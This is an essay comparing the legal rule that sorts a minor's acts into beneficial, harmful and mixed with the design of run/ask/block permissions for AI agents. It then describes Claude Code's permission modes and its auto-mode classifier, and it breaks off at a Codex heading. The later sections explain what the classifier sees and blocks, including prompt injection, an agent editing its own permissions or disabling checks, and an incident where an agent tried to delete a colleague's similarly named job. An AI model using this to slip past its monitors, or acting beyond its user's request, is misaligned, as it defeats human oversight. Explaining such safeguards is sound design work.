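# Tiering AI agent permissions by whether an action can only benefit, only harm, or both

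## What would it mean to treat an AI agent's actions like a minor's?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or paying for things, rather than only producing text. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a transition from models that generate content to agents that plan and execute complex tasks with limited human involvement, increasingly as personal assistants and virtual coworkers. Such an assistant needs access to its user's accounts to be useful, but that access also lets it do damage there. Somebody therefore has to decide which actions it may take alone, which a person must approve first, and which it may not take at all.

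Several legal systems have long sorted a minor's acts by whether they can only benefit the child, only harm the child, or do either. A child old enough to bargain may do the first kind freely, may not do the second, and needs a parent's approval for the third. Whether this would also work for AI agents depends first on how an agent acts and where someone can intervene.

### Tool calls and permissions

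An agent's language model can only produce text. The software around it supplies a list of tools, such as searching the mailbox, adding a calendar entry or charging the card, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, that gives the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to work out its next step. The way agents connect to tools is becoming standard. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point to the Model Context Protocol, a public specification of how agents connect to tools and data sources.

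A household assistant might have access to one person's email, calendar, files and payment card. The user writes that the boiler is making a noise again and that somebody should look at it this week. The assistant searches the mailbox for last year's invoice, opens the calendar to find a free afternoon, emails the heating engineer, reads the reply, enters the appointment and pays a $60 deposit. The user doesn't have to watch any of these six tool calls.

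A permission system gives each tool call an agent requests one of three outcomes. *Run* means the software executes the call at once. *Ask* means the software holds the call until a person approves or refuses it. *Block* means the software refuses the call, and the agent has to find another way or give up. The user might let the calendar lookup run, want to be asked about the deposit, and have the software block any call that deletes the folder of tax records.

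An AI agent can hardly ask its user about every action. Blycha and colleagues define an agent as a system that selects and takes actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action", so an assistant that stopped six times to ask about a boiler would barely count as one. Never asking is no better, since the agent could pay a swindler with the same card it uses to pay the engineer. A permission system therefore needs a principle for deciding which actions require approval.

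### The three-way rule and its appeal

The three-way rule applies to the discerning minor, a child, usually at least seven years old, who understands what buying and selling do but is not yet of age. The rule sorts the child's acts by how an act of that type can affect the child's own estate. An act that can only add to the estate, such as accepting a gift, is valid without an adult's approval. An act that can only reduce it, such as giving property away, is void no matter who approves it. An act that could do either, such as a sale, is suspended and has no effect until the guardian approves it. The guardian is the parent or other person with the power to approve such acts, and must use that power in the child's interest.

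The rule appeals to permission designers because its categories of valid, suspended and void correspond to run, ask and block. It was also made for an actor rather like the household assistant, capable enough to be useful but not yet trusted to act unsupervised. Sorting acts by kind is useful only for such an actor, because an infant can do nothing valid and an adult can validly do nearly anything.

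Another advantage of the rule is that it depends on the type of act, not on how a particular bargain turns out. A shopkeeper can know that a child's purchase needs a parent's approval without deciding whether the price is fair. Similarly, software can easily recognise that a tool call is a payment. Judging whether the payment is wise is much harder, and the rule leaves that to a person.

### Earlier comparisons between AI systems and minors

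Much of the existing comparison comes from scholars of Islamic law, which divides legal capacity into two parts. A person has the capacity to hold rights and owe obligations from birth. The capacity to act with legal effect develops as the mind matures, and a discerning child has it only in part. In *The Legal Capacity (al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective*, Sitiris and Busari (2024) ask whether an AI robot could count as a minor, with a guardian acting for it in contracts. Their answer is mostly no. They reason that a robot's choices derive from human programming and that a robot does not fit the stages through which a person acquires capacity, such as the stage of discernment from seven to puberty. They conclude that AI lacks the traits for the full capacity of a natural person, but that Islamic law could still accept it as an artificial person,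 and that its owner or operator should be liable for injuries it causes.

They find a more promising model in interdiction, a restriction on someone's power to act or to deal with property. Guardianship of a child is largely meant to protect the child. But the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law, also permits the interdiction of certain adults to protect the public, including the ignorant physician and the bankrupt who promises services and cannot deliver them. This precedent is slightly awkward for the three-way rule, which classifies actions only by their effect on the actor's own estate. If we restrict an AI system to keep other people safe, that is the wrong effect to classify by.

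Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026), in *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, reach a similar view of capacity but prefer another analogy. They discuss smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically once set conditions are met. They argue that an AI system lacks reason in the sense that Islamic law requires and so cannot be a party to a contract. It can serve as a restricted agent, with authority only for acts fixed in advance, while the principal, the person for whom it acts, is liable. Their main precedent is the slave whom a master had licensed to trade, and who could bind the master in business without being liable for the debts. They also compare the AI system to a child under a guardian, but in much less depth. They are inconsistent about the principal's liability. In one place they allow that a principal may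 escape liability when the AI breaks its coded limits, and in another they hold that the human bears every loss, including losses caused by bugs.

*Legal Capacity of the Intelligent Facilitator and its Impact on Responsibility* (2021) denies that a software agent has any discernment. It describes such a program as "unconscious and undiscerning", however intelligent and expert it may be, and argues that even calling its role agency assumes what has to be proved. If that is right as a matter of law, an AI agent should be compared to an infant rather than a ten-year-old, and sorting its actions by benefit and harm no longer applies.

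Besides discernment, the comparison with a minor faces another obstacle. The household assistant has only its user's money to spend, and jurists treat a child who acts for somebody else separately from one who acts on his or her own account. *The Legal Enforceability of Contracts made by Electronic Agents under Islamic Law* (Almajid, 2010), a doctoral thesis on Saudi Arabia, describes the dispute over whether a minor can be an agent. Most jurists bar even a discerning minor from serving as anyone's agent, on the ground that a person who cannot act for himself should not act for others. The Hanafis allow it, with or without the guardian's permission, because an agent only represents what the principal wants. Saudi courts follow the majority. By the thesis's account, neither group divides a child agent's acts into beneficial, harmful and mixed.

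The division does appear elsewhere in the thesis, where a minor appoints an agent. Some jurists permit the appointment if it is certain to benefit the minor, but for renting and buying, where the benefit is uncertain, the agent's actions depend on the guardian's approval. (Almajid's examples of certain benefit are divorce, gift and charity, which is odd, since giving something away leaves the child poorer.) Applying the three-way rule to AI agents therefore means borrowing from the law on a child's own affairs. A child sent on an errand with someone else's money is a closer legal comparison, but a different rule applies to that case.

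Almajid finds that electronic agents fail the traditional tests because they are not adults, cannot consent to the relationship, and cannot be held liable, but still argues for a reform that would let competent software qualify. Jurists required agents to be adult and of sound judgement to make sure they could do the job. That requirement rests on juristic reasoning, not on the Qur'an or the recorded practice of the Prophet, and jurists may make exceptions when the public interest calls for them. Whether or not this is sound jurisprudence, it makes capacity a matter of competence, which engineers can test.

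Blycha and colleagues use the minor mainly as a contrast to the AI agent. They describe the law as governing conduct through a feedback loop: a person knows the law, acts, bears the consequences, and remembers them the next time. For a minor, they write, the law divides this loop between child and parent. The loop still works because the parent acts at the child's speed and can supervise each act. Current arrangements divide the loop in the same way between an AI agent and a responsible person, but there it fails. The agent acts at machine speed across many instances, the person cannot supervise each act, and a sanction imposed afterwards has no demonstrated effect on what the agent does next. Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry of agents, coupled with legal instruments that software checks at the moment of each act, so that the responsible person's judgement is already in place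 when the agent acts.

They offer the loop as an illustration and do not claim that it states the law with complete accuracy. The point about speed still matters for the three-way rule, because the middle category assumes a guardian with time to think. A guardian has that time when a ten-year-old wants to sell a bicycle, but the household assistant could draft forty emails before its user had read the first request for approval.

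None of these works applies the three-way rule to an agent's permissions, and nothing else published in English or German appears to do so, though scholars writing in Arabic, Turkish or Chinese may have. Saparwadi and colleagues come nearest, proposing that a well-programmed AI has "functional tamyiz" (*tamyiz* is Arabic for discernment), which they define as the ability to distinguish beneficial from detrimental actions in making a contract. They also remark that a young child needs a guardian for some acts and not for others. Together, these ideas come close to the three-way rule, but they use them to justify letting an AI system execute contracts at all, and never sort its actions into the rule's three categories. They also credit the system with discernment on weak grounds, namely that it can verify coded conditions and reject input that does not meet them. An assistant could check the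 reference number on an invoice and still fail to notice that the boiler did not need replacing.

### Legal personhood and the design of permissions

Most of this literature is about what place an AI system can have in law, such as whether it can be a party to a contract, hold rights, or be held responsible for harm. Some positions fall between full legal personhood and none. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, treats legal personhood as a bundle of separable parts and defends partial legal capacity, an idea from German civil law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) considers "legal actorship without legal personhood", under which an agent could make contracts for its principal without owning anything the contracts yield.

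Tribunals and companies have been more cautious. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues discuss, the airline argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible. Blycha and colleagues also quote a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told investors that it is unclear whether an agent's actions could create binding obligations for its user.

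A permission system can operate before courts decide whether an AI is an agent in the legal sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that agents in computer science are tools that augment human capacity, whereas legal agency extends the legal personality of the principal. The household assistant is already an agent in the computer science sense. When its software blocks a payment, it prevents the transfer without any court having declared the payment void. The user who approves the $60 deposit is deciding how to spend their own money, not curing a defect in someone else's contract.

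An AI agent has no reason in the jurists' sense and no estate of its own. These are the strongest objections to calling it a minor, but they do not by themselves count against using the rule to design permissions, which is a practical matter. Suppose designers sort tool calls by whether an action of that type can only benefit, only harm, or do either. The sorting is good if the calls it allows are safe to run, the calls it blocks are ones the user would never want, and the calls it sends to a person are ones where that person's judgement improves the outcome. It could meet these conditions even though software is nothing like a child, but it could also fail for reasons that seldom troubled the jurists, whose minors made few bargains, slowly, and with their own property.

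## How does the law sort a minor's acts?

The clearest short statement of the three-way rule is in the Majalla, the civil code that the Ottoman Empire drew from Hanafi law and enacted in stages from 1869. C. A. Hooper's English version, the *Ottoman Civil Code*, opens with a report by the drafting commission, which explains that members of the new civil courts did not know Islamic jurisprudence and that the Hanafi literature was vast and full of disagreement. The commission therefore set out to write a single book of accepted opinions that was easy to consult. The rule on minors had to work for officials who were not scholars, and they could apply it in three steps: decide whether the child is discerning, identify the type of act, and look up the legal effect of that type.

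### Is the child discerning?

Article 943 of the Majalla defines a discerning minor by understanding rather than by a fixed age. Such a child knows that a seller loses ownership and a buyer gains it, and can tell a flagrant misrepresentation, which the article puts at five in ten (roughly half the value), from a small one. Hooper calls this child a minor "of perfect understanding" and the guardian a tutor. Under article 966, a child who lacks this understanding cannot validly dispose of property, even if the guardian agrees.

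The Egyptian and German codes replace the test with an age. Egypt's Civil Code, enacted by *Law No. 131 of 1948 Concerning the Issuance of the Civil Code* (1948), treats every child under seven as lacking discernment and makes all the child's acts of disposal void. Capacity is then partial until majority at twenty-one. In Germany, capacity is partial from seven to eighteen, as set out in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English version of the code, *German Civil Code* (2002). An age is cruder than a test of understanding, since some six-year-olds understand a sale, but a shopkeeper can ask a child's age more easily than assess what the child understands.

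Failing this step invalidates even an act that costs the child nothing. *Transactions of Minors in English and German Law* (Brunold, 2022) gives the example of a six-year-old in Germany, who can neither buy sweets, however cheap, nor validly accept them as a gift.

Even for a discerning child, the rule governs only legal acts, such as a sale or a gift, whose effects come from the law. Breaking a vase is a factual act. The vase is broken whatever the law provides, so the law can only make someone pay. Under article 960 of the Majalla, even a child without discernment must make good the loss from destroying another person's property. An Egyptian court may order such a child to pay fair compensation if the victim cannot get it from whoever is responsible for the child. In Germany, Brunold explains, a child under seven owes nothing, while an older one is liable unless too immature to understand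 the responsibility. None of these rules depends on the guardian's approval.

### What type of act is it?

Article 967 of the Majalla gives the discerning minor the powers described by the three-way rule. Its example of a purely beneficial act is accepting a gift, and its example of a purely harmful one is making a gift. The guardian should permit a contract that could turn out either way only if it seems to be to the minor's advantage. (One text of the Majalla in circulation online has "imperfect" for "perfect" understanding in this article, which would hand these powers to the very children who have just lost them under article 966. Hooper's version has "perfect".)

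The article gives an example of a mixed act. If a discerning minor sells property without permission, the sale depends on the guardian's assent, even if the price is more than the property is worth. This is because a sale is a contract "where it is not certain whether it will be for his advantage". The uncertainty applies to sales as a type, so a sale at a good price still counts as a mixed act.

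Suppose a ten-year-old sells a neighbour a bicycle worth $80 for $100. Classifying the sale by its outcome would require someone to establish what the bicycle was worth, whether the neighbour could pay, and whether the child needed it to get to school. Answering those questions is the guardian's job. If a good price made approval unnecessary, the child and the neighbour would answer them first, and the guardian would hear about the sale only if something went wrong. Classifying by type instead takes up guardians' time with approving bargains that no sensible person would refuse.

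### The German test of legal advantage

German law reaches the same result about bargains but states the rule more exactly. Under section 107 of the German Civil Code, a minor needs the consent of a legal representative, usually the parents, for any declaration that does not bring the minor "merely a legal benefit". EVZ's *Contracts with minors*, a guide from the European Consumer Centre Germany, describes a minor who pays €400 for a product that normally costs €700. The purchase still needs consent because the minor takes on a duty to pay, and the €300 saving is legally irrelevant.

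Section 107 divides acts into two classes, while the Majalla divides them into three. Under Section 107, a minor's gift to a friend is in the same class as a purchase, but a separate limit on what parents may approve rules out most such gifts.

*BGB Allgemeiner Teil* (Grigoleit and Herresthal, 2014) gives a working definition of a legally disadvantageous act as one that removes or restricts any of the minor's rights or adds to the minor's duties. Accepting a gift is not disadvantageous under this definition, and neither is having a debt forgiven. An interest-free loan is, because the minor must repay the money, and even borrowing a book is, because the minor must return it. Brunold adds that a "free" phone app usually is too, since the user gives up personal data in exchange. The test can also prevent a minor from getting rid of property that does more harm than good. Giving away contaminated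 land might save its owner large clean-up costs, but a minor could not do it alone because it means giving up a right.

If the definition were taken literally, a minor could do almost nothing. Grigoleit and Herresthal point out that practically every transaction carries some remote risk of a legal burden, such as having to hand the thing back if the deal is later undone. Scholars disagree about how to decide which burdens are too slight to count. Some ask whether the burden arises directly from the transaction. Others ask whether a guardian ought to check it. Grigoleit and Herresthal combine the two tests, and would disregard a remote burden if it poses no real danger to the minor and so leaves the guardian little to decide.

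The courts have worked this out mainly through gifts of land. In BGH (2004), decided on 25 November, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mother's gift of her home to her two minor sons. The property already carried a charge, which allowed a creditor to have it sold to recover a debt. The mother kept the right to use the home for life without paying. She could also demand it back if a son died before her, or if the sons sold or mortgaged any of it without her agreement. In return, she would keep paying the interest and repayments on the charge, and for any unusual repairs. The land registry refused to record the transfer, reasoning that the arrangement was not purely beneficial to the boys and so needed approval from an independent guardian or a court.

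The judges disagreed. They separated the agreement to give the home from the transfer of ownership, because German law treats these as two legal acts. The agreement did burden the boys, who might have to return the home and pay for any damage to it. But the registry had to record only the transfer, so the judges assessed only that. They held that acquiring property carries a legal disadvantage if it could oblige the minor to pay from his other assets, not just lose the property. The creditor's charge reduced the gift's value but created no such disadvantage, because the creditor could pursue only the home. The mother's right to use the home didn't create one either, since she was bearing the costs.

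Land tax was a harder case because owners owe it personally, so on a literal reading no gift of land could ever be purely beneficial. The judges looked to the purpose of section 107, which is to stop minors from squandering what they own. The drafters had chosen a formal test because a transaction's economic effects can be very hard to determine, and the judges refused to replace it with an economic one. But they disregarded a closed list of burdens that are limited in amount and so slight that no guardian acting in the child's interests would refuse consent because of them. They included land tax because an owner can normally pay it from the land's income. They left open whether the list also covers larger occasional charges, such as a contribution to local roadworks.

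The closed list is a sensible compromise because it spares guardians some pointless approvals and a notary can apply it without valuing the house. But it does not always match what a parent would consider a good present. According to Grigoleit and Herresthal's account of the case law, a minor can accept a mortgaged house without approval, however little it is worth after subtracting the debt. A debt-free flat with a reliable tenant needs approval, because the new owner becomes the landlord and takes on a landlord's liabilities. Even an empty flat needs approval, because its owner has duties towards the other owners in the building.

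### Is being paid a benefit?

Most German lawyers hold that receiving money one is owed, unlike receiving a gift, is not purely beneficial. The Federal Court of Justice agreed in *Erfüllungswirkung einer Zahlung an einen Betreuten* (2015). The claimant was an adult under guardianship who needed his guardian's consent in financial matters, which by statute put him in the position of a minor over seven. In July 2010, without his guardian's knowledge, he withdrew €1,221.28 from a bank account he had inherited from his mother and immediately handed the cash to somebody else. He then sued the bank for the same amount and won in all three courts.

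The judges distinguished two effects of the withdrawal. The man became the owner of the cash, which only benefited him and so needed no consent. But a payment normally also extinguishes the debt, and losing a claim is a legal disadvantage, whatever the creditor receives in exchange. Because the guardian had not consented, the bank still owed him the money, whether or not it knew about the guardianship. The bank could recover only what the man still had, which was his claim against the person who took the cash, and he had already offered to transfer that claim to the bank.

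Making a bank pay twice addresses a real danger, though it seems harsh and a minority of scholars reject the doctrine. Cash in hand is much easier to lose than a balance in an account, and this man parted with his at once. Roman lawyers had seen the same problem. Under Justinian's Institutes, the official textbook of Roman law issued in 533, a debtor who paid a child without the guardian's authority had to pay again if the child wasted the money or lost it to a thief, but could refuse if the child still had it.

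### What happens to a mixed act?

A purely beneficial act is valid immediately, even if the guardian objects. Legal systems differ more over mixed acts, which the minor has, in a sense, already done but which somebody still has to approve.

Under the Majalla, a mixed act is suspended until the guardian assents. Section 108 of the German Civil Code works the same way but adds rules to keep the other party from waiting indefinitely. That party can demand a decision from the parents, who then have two weeks to approve, and silence counts as refusal. Until the parents approve, the other party may also withdraw. A party who knew the child was a minor can't withdraw, unless the child falsely claimed to have permission and the party believed it. If the child comes of age while the contract is still suspended, the child can approve it instead of the parents.

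German law does not let parents approve every act afterwards. Under section 111, a one-sided act, such as giving notice to end a contract, has no effect unless the parents consented beforehand. This is probably because the recipient has no say in the matter and needs to know at once whether the contract is over. Even if the parents did consent, the recipient can promptly reject the notice unless the minor produces the consent in writing or the parents have already told the recipient of it.

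In Egypt a mixed act is voidable: it takes effect at once but can be cancelled. Only the minor's side can cancel it, because under the Egyptian code a party cannot rely on the other's right of annulment. The right ends if the guardian, the court or the minor, once of age, ratifies the contract. Otherwise it lapses when the minor turns twenty-four, three years after coming of age. If the minor's side cancels, both parties return to their positions before the contract, except that the minor gives back only the benefit he or she actually got from it, so a sixteen-year-old who bought a motorbike and wrecked it might have little to give back.

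| | Effect before anyone decides | If nobody ever decides |
|---|---|---|
| Majalla | None; the act waits for the guardian | The act never takes effect |
| German Civil Code | None; the act waits for the parents | The act never takes effect, and it fails two weeks after the other party demands an answer |
| Egyptian code | Full effect, subject to cancellation | The act becomes final three years after majority |

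Suspended and voidable contracts differ in practice when the guardian is busy or forgetful. A suspended contract protects the child by default but delays good bargains along with bad ones. A voidable contract lets good bargains go ahead, but a bad one stands unless somebody notices it in time, and cancelling helps only if the parties can still undo what they have done. Designers of an AI agent's permission system face the same choice when they decide whether the agent should hold a payment until the user answers, or make the payment and let the user claim it back.

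Both the Majalla and the German code let guardians approve whole classes of acts in advance, for instance by giving a child pocket money or permission to trade, so guardians don't have to review every purchase.

### Why can't a guardian approve a purely harmful act?

A guardian can approve the sale of a child's bicycle but not a gift of it, because the gift is void. Brunold defines void as "a legal nothing", so a later approval has nothing to act on. Egypt takes the same position. Under article 141 of its code, ratification cannot cure a void contract, anyone with an interest may rely on its being void, and a judge may declare it void without being asked. These rules explain what it means to call the gift void, but the reason the guardian cannot approve it lies in the purpose of the guardian's power.

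Under the Majalla, a guardian approves a contract if it is to the minor's advantage, and not otherwise. When a child sells a bicycle, the guardian can weigh the price against what the bicycle is worth to the child. A gift brings nothing back to the child's estate, so a guardian who applies this standard honestly can never approve one. Allowing approval would therefore help only careless or dishonest guardians. The people best placed to talk a child out of an inheritance are often the relatives who manage it. Making the gift void protects the child from the guardian as well as from strangers.

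German law reaches nearly the same result by limiting what parents can approve. Grigoleit and Herresthal explain that parents can consent to a minor's act only as far as they could have carried it out themselves on the minor's behalf. Under section 1641 of the code, parents may not give away a child's property, so they cannot validly consent to the child giving it away. The section makes an exception for gifts that moral duty or common decency calls for, such as an ordinary birthday present.

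The Majalla has no such exception in article 967, which shows a weakness in calling gifts purely harmful. A child who gives a friend a toy loses the toy but may be better off in every other way. The label is accurate only because the rule counts only the child's estate. English law takes the opposite view and generally lets minors dispose of what they own. Brunold cites *Taylor v Johnston* (1882), in which a dying girl who was still a minor gave money to her aunt, and the court upheld the gift when the girl's executrix challenged it.

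### Jurists and legislators who reject the rule

The three-way rule is Hanafi doctrine, and other schools of Islamic law never accepted all of it. Shafi'i jurists and most jurists of the Imami school, the largest in Shia Islam, reject nearly all of a child's transactions, even if the child is discerning and the guardian agrees. Hanbali jurists generally accept a discerning child's dealings if the guardian permits them, and allow trivial purchases without permission.

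Part of the dispute concerns a verse of the Qur'an (4:6), which tells guardians to test orphans until they reach marriageable age, and to hand over their property once they show sound judgement. The Hanafis argue that a guardian can test a child properly only by letting the child trade, so a child's trades must be capable of being valid. Shafi'i jurists reply that the child can haggle while the guardian concludes the contract, which would show the child's judgement without putting any property at risk. This is a strong reply on testing, but it gives up the practical benefit of the Hanafi rule, which lets a child accept a gift, or agree a sale for later approval, without a guardian present.

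The idea that a child may gain without approval is much older than the Majalla. Under Justinian's Institutes (1.21), a ward, meaning a child below puberty with a guardian in place of a father, needed the guardian's authority to worsen his or her position but not to improve it. A ward acting alone could therefore accept a promise of money but not make one. If the ward alone made a two-sided contract, such as a sale or hire, the other party was bound and the ward was not. English law still produces a similar result. Brunold describes *Warwick v Bruce*, in which a minor had agreed to buy all the potatoes in a field and had paid nearly half the price. When the seller took many of the potatoes himself, the minor sued him and won, although the seller could not have enforced the contract against the minor.

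Roman law judged inheritances by type rather than by outcome. A ward needed the guardian's authority to accept any inheritance, even a profitable one that carried no risk of loss, because heirs took on the dead person's debts and inheritances as a type were therefore dangerous. The Majalla's example of the sale above value follows the same reasoning. The Roman guardian also had to be present and give authority during the transaction. Approval given afterwards or by letter had no effect, so Roman law had no equivalent of the suspended contract. The Roman passage also differs from the Majalla on harmful acts. It allows a ward to worsen his or her position with the guardian's authority and names no class of acts that the guardian cannot authorize.

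New South Wales classifies a minor's transactions by outcome. Under its Minors (Property and Contracts) Act 1970, a minor who understands a transaction is bound by it if taking part was for the minor's benefit at the time. A sale can bind if the price was not manifestly inadequate, and a gift can bind if it was reasonable when the minor made it. If the parties disagree, a court decides. A minor who is not bound can generally repudiate the transaction until the age of nineteen.

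The Act's approach gives better answers in the cases that the three-way rule handles badly. The neighbour who paid $100 for an $80 bicycle could keep it, and a child's sensible present to a friend would stand. But the Act cannot offer certainty at the time of the transaction. The neighbour may believe that the price was fair, but only a judge can settle the matter, perhaps years later and with evidence about what second-hand bicycles were selling for. The three-way rule gives some wrong answers, but it lets people know where they stand before they act. A permission system for AI agents also needs an answer in advance, because it has to run, hold or block a tool call before there is any outcome to judge.

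## How do current systems decide which agent actions need approval?

Some of the most detailed permission rules now in use govern coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Coding agents are hard to supervise because a single tool, the command line, can do almost anything, from listing a folder to deleting a company's database. A rule based only on the tool's name would therefore be almost useless. OpenAI also publishes rules for agents that operate a browser or a desktop, whose work is closer to the household assistant's.

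### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code's users decide how closely to supervise it by picking one of the six permission modes listed in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without a question | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus edits and common file commands in the working folder | Claude Code asks the user |
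| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a classifier approves where auto mode is available | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, edits in the working folder, and whatever a classifier approves | Claude Code usually blocks them, and the agent looks for another way |
| Don't ask | Reading, plus anything the user approved in advance | Claude Code blocks them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Claude Code asks about or refuses a handful of actions |

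In accept-edits mode, the agent can delete files in the working folder without asking for approval. Anthropic suggests this mode for people who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each one. The user can cancel a change afterwards, as with a mixed act in Egypt, but only if an earlier version exists. A file that the agent deletes before anyone has saved a copy may be lost permanently.

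Users and organisations can add their own rules to any mode. An allow rule lets a tool or command run, an ask rule makes the system ask the user first, and a deny rule blocks it. As Anthropic explains, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is narrower. If a company denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, its programmers can't make an exception for the harmless command that lists files there. This is clumsy, but a company can write a deny rule without worrying about what its employees have allowed. Deny rules apply even in bypass mode, where allow rules have no effect because nearly everything runs anyway.

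No allow rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the whole disk, the user's home folder or the working folder itself. In auto and bypass modes, Claude Code asks a user at a terminal to approve the deletion. If the user doesn't respond within two minutes, it refuses the deletion and suggests something else to the agent. Claude Code can miss a command written in an unusual way, and since late 2026 a user in bypass mode can turn the question off through a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic advises doing so only in an isolated environment whose contents the user can do without.

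### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic released a preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By late November it was the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Sessions that run with no person present still start in Manual mode, as do those of organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

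In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the same three plans, so the change matters beyond programming. Anthropic justifies auto mode largely with tests in which the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than people did.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, but it ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. It then approves reading and most edits inside the working folder. Edits to certain files there, including the agent's own settings, go to the classifier even if the user has a rule allowing them. Nearly everything else also goes to the classifier, including shell commands that change something, web requests and calls to outside services.

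Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. In the first stage, the model gives a one-word verdict on the action, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through it before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but let a few more dangerous actions through.

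The classifier receives what the user wrote, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code leaves the agent's own explanations out of the requests it sends to the classifier, so that the agent cannot argue its way past a block. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, to guard against prompt injection. Prompt injection is text hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page, and written to make the agent act against its user. Without those results, if an agent cancels a job numbered abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

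Anthropic also tried adding the agent's explanations and the tool results to the classifier's input, but this made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Given only tool calls, the classifier caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. A classifier can evidently recognise a deletion from the tool call alone, but it needs the user's messages to determine whether the deletion is a problem.

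The classifier is also instructed to assess what a command would do, not just how it is worded. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the classifier assesses the script. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for unsaved work and gives the classifier the result. The same command can therefore pass in one folder and fail in another, so auto mode, unlike the Majalla, doesn't sort actions purely by type.

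### What auto mode blocks

Anthropic describes the classifier's targets as actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". Its documentation lists several dozen. By default, the classifier blocks destructive actions such as mass deletion from cloud storage, the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session, and a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Other entries concern data leaving the user's control, such as sending confidential code to a public website.

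The classifier also blocks some actions that need not cause any loss themselves. It stops the agent from approving its own proposed changes, disabling a project's automatic checks, or typing into Claude Code's own window to alter its permissions. It also blocks granting someone access to a repository, even though that is easy to reverse. These actions make it harder for people to notice or prevent other harm, and a test for irreversible loss alone would miss them.

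Approval also depends on ownership. The agent may delete jobs that it started earlier in the same session, but it may delete a database or similar resource that it didn't create only if the user named it. An incident that Anthropic recorded shows why. A user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

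By default, the classifier allows the agent to install software that the project already lists as required, make read-only web requests, and use a password or key with the service it belongs to. It also allows the agent to push changes to the project's shared copy, including the main branch that everyone works from. Auto mode previously blocked pushes directly to main, according to Anthropic's earlier engineering account. A push can usually be undone, but colleagues may already be working from it by then, so reasonable designers could choose either to allow or to block it.

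What counts as "outside your environment" depends on what the user has told the software. According to Anthropic, the classifier at first trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the project connected to it. Everything else, including the company's own storage, is external until somebody adds it to a list of trusted places. People write these entries in ordinary prose, as if describing the company's systems to a new engineer. Uploading a report to a company's internal drive might therefore fail before the drive is listed and succeed afterward, although the upload is equally reversible in both cases.

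The classifier ignores any such list stored with the project, because otherwise a programmer who downloaded a stranger's project could unknowingly download permissions with it.

### Who can override a block in auto mode?

Anthropic divides the classifier's prohibitions into soft and hard ones. Most are soft, meaning that an exception in the settings or a specific request from the user overrides them. A user can authorise a force push by asking the agent to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo". General permission to force-push isn't enough either, because the user has to identify what makes the action dangerous, in this case the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the classifier will block the next force push unless the user made clear that the permission was ongoing.

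Users can also add prohibitions by stating them in the conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes it would otherwise allow, until the user withdraws the instruction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if it removes the message containing the instruction, the prohibition no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

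A hard prohibition applies whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending data to places that the user's settings don't treat as trusted. It comes closest to making an act void, but a user who insists on sending the data can still switch to another mode, run the command personally, or replace the built-in rule in their own settings. Only an organisation can set a prohibition that its programmers can't override, by placing a deny rule in the settings it manages centrally. An individual programmer's exception can override the organisation's soft prohibitions.

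When one agent delegates to another, the first agent's instruction looks like a user request to the second agent, so a task that no person asked for would seem fully authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, checks each action while it works, and reviews the whole job at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the classifier adds a warning to the second agent's report but doesn't withhold it.

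### When auto mode returns control to the user

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code normally returns the refusal and a reason to the agent instead of asking the user, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. Auto mode pauses and starts asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and it resumes when the user approves the next action. If no person is available to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier doesn't return a decision.

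So auto mode nearly abolishes the middle category. Most actions either run or fail, and approval is mainly for agents that keep running into the same wall. A few questions survive. The software still asks when one of the user's ask rules matches, when a connected tool requires a person's answer, and the first time the agent uses one of its file tools to read outside the working folder. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. (Production systems are the ones that customers are using.)

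Blocking an action and leaving the agent to find a safer alternative may suit programming better than household errands. An agent that can't delete files can often rename them instead, but an assistant that can't pay the heating engineer's deposit has no obvious safer way to pay it.

### How Codex uses a sandbox

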